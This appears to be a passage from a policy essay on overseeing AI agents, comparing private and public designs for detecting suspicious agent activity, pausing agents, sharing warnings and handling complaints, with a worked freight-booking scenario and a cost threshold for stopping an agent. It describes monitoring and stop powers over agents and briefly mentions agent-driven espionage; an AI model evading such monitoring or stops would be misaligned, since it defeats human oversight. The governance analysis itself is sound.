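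In Britain, a bank that suspects a payment can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal holds the payment for up to 31 more days unless a court extends the period. These periods are much too long for agents, but the principle that a private company can pause an action briefly and only a public body can prolong the pause is worth copying.

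### A clearing house or an international body?

An industry clearing house could pass on warnings within minutes, without waiting for governments to agree. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A clearing house for agents would also need receiving organisations, such as the freight broker, as members so that they get the warnings. If members used it to decide together whose agents to block, they could shut out a new competitor, and competition authorities might reasonably object.

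An international body could give all countries the same core patterns and a place to settle disagreements. Governments have had a network of AI institutes since 2024, but it compares testing methods and has no authority over agents. A body can influence governments without a treaty, as the Financial Action Task Force does by publishing a list of weak performers, which can make foreign banks wary of the countries on it. Agreement would be harder for agents, because a state that sponsors espionage like the 2025 campaign would have little interest in helping others detect it. The body could start with patterns that detect activity nearly every government wants to stop, such as password theft.

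### How sure should someone be before stopping an agent?

The answer depends on the cost of being wrong. Let P be the probability that an alert is correct, L the loss that stopping the agent would prevent, and C the cost of stopping a lawful agent by mistake. Stopping it reduces the expected loss if P × L is greater than (1 − P) × C, which means:

P > C / (L + C)

If L is the 140,400-euro refund fraud, and a ten-minute pause costs a lawful customer 5 euros, the pause is worthwhile when P is above about 0.004%, provided someone checks the alert in that time. If stopping the agent for a weekend makes the goods miss their ship and costs 20,000 euros, P has to be above 12.5%. An alert that is correct 1% of the time can therefore justify the ten-minute pause but not the weekend stop.

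The broker might calculate differently, because it would suffer the 140,400-euro loss from a fraud, while the manufacturer would pay nearly all the cost of a false alarm. Almost any suspicion would therefore justify a long stop from the broker's point of view. Good oversight rules have to limit how long the broker can act alone, or make the broker pay for some of its mistakes.

### Two complete allocations

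The table gives one mainly private and one mainly public design. The time limits are proposals.

| Power | Mainly private | Mainly public |
|---|---|---|
| Set the patterns | A clearing house of developers, operators and receiving organisations; outside assessors publish the error rates | National regulators, using a common core from an international body; companies may add rules for their own systems |
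| See the logs | Each company keeps its own; assessors read samples under contract | Each company keeps its own; a national unit can open specific records with a court's approval |
| Judge the alerts | The company that raised the alert, after asking the operator | The company first, then the national unit if the company wants a longer stop |
| Stop an agent | Any company that handles the action, for up to 24 hours, or longer if it confirms its suspicion | Any company that handles the action, for up to one hour; the national unit for up to 72 more; then only a court |
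| Hear complaints | An arbitration panel that can order members to pay | An ombudsman in any participating country, then the courts |

Suppose a flood hits Jakarta and the manufacturer's customer urgently needs pumps. By 15:00 on Saturday in Singapore, which is 08:00 in Germany, the freight agent has made eighteen bookings and asked the broker to release the crates to a haulier it has never used. All of this is lawful, but it matches a pattern for cargo theft, so the broker's software stops the agent. The last suitable ship stops accepting cargo at noon on Monday.

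Under the private design, the broker notifies the manufacturer and the clearing house, and three other brokers also block the agent. If an employee in Germany sends proof of the customer's order at 17:00 in Singapore, the broker can let the agent continue within minutes, but the other brokers still have to read the correction. If nobody answers, the stop expires at 15:00 on Sunday, which leaves 21 hours to deliver the crates. But the broker might treat the silence as confirmation and keep the agent blocked. The arbitration panel would then hear the case after the ship had left, and it could award compensation only if the manufacturer belonged to the scheme.

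Under the public design, the broker has until 16:00 on Saturday to release the agent or refer the case to Singapore's national unit. The unit asks its German counterpart whether the order is genuine. If someone is on duty there, the agent could be working again that evening. Otherwise, the Singapore unit might keep the agent stopped until 16:00 on Tuesday, and the pumps would miss the ship. The manufacturer could then complain to an ombudsman in Germany, get reasons and claim compensation, even if it had never joined an industry scheme. A decision in Singapore would still not bind a broker in Malaysia that had blocked the agent because of the same warning.

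The private design works better if the companies can reach each other and the broker is reasonable. The public design offers more protection if either condition fails, but it is expensive because it needs national units staffed at weekends. A combination would probably serve the manufacturer best, with a short private pause that expires automatically, a public decision on any extension, and a right of complaint that doesn't depend on membership. In either design, the broker could have held back only the release of the crates to the new haulier. That would have prevented a theft, and the eighteen bookings could have stayed in place.

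### Putting a mistake right

European law already has a procedure for a similar problem. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform that suspends a user must normally give reasons and let them complain for free for at least six months. It must not let software alone decide the complaint. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision isn't binding. These rules were written for platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, so they would probably not cover the broker's own booking system.

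A version for agents would need to give a first answer within hours. Whoever sent the warning should also have to send the correction to everyone who received it, because an apology from one broker doesn't lift the blocks at the other three. The explanation can leave out the exact threshold, because disclosing it would help thieves, but it should identify the bookings and the haulier so that the manufacturer can produce the right documents.

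Compensation needs an exception for short pauses. If the broker had to pay for every ten-minute pause that proved unnecessary, it might stop checking. But it should pay if it kept the agent blocked after receiving proof of the order, or never looked at the proof. The customer in Jakarta should also be able to complain, since it has no contract with the broker and is still waiting for pumps.
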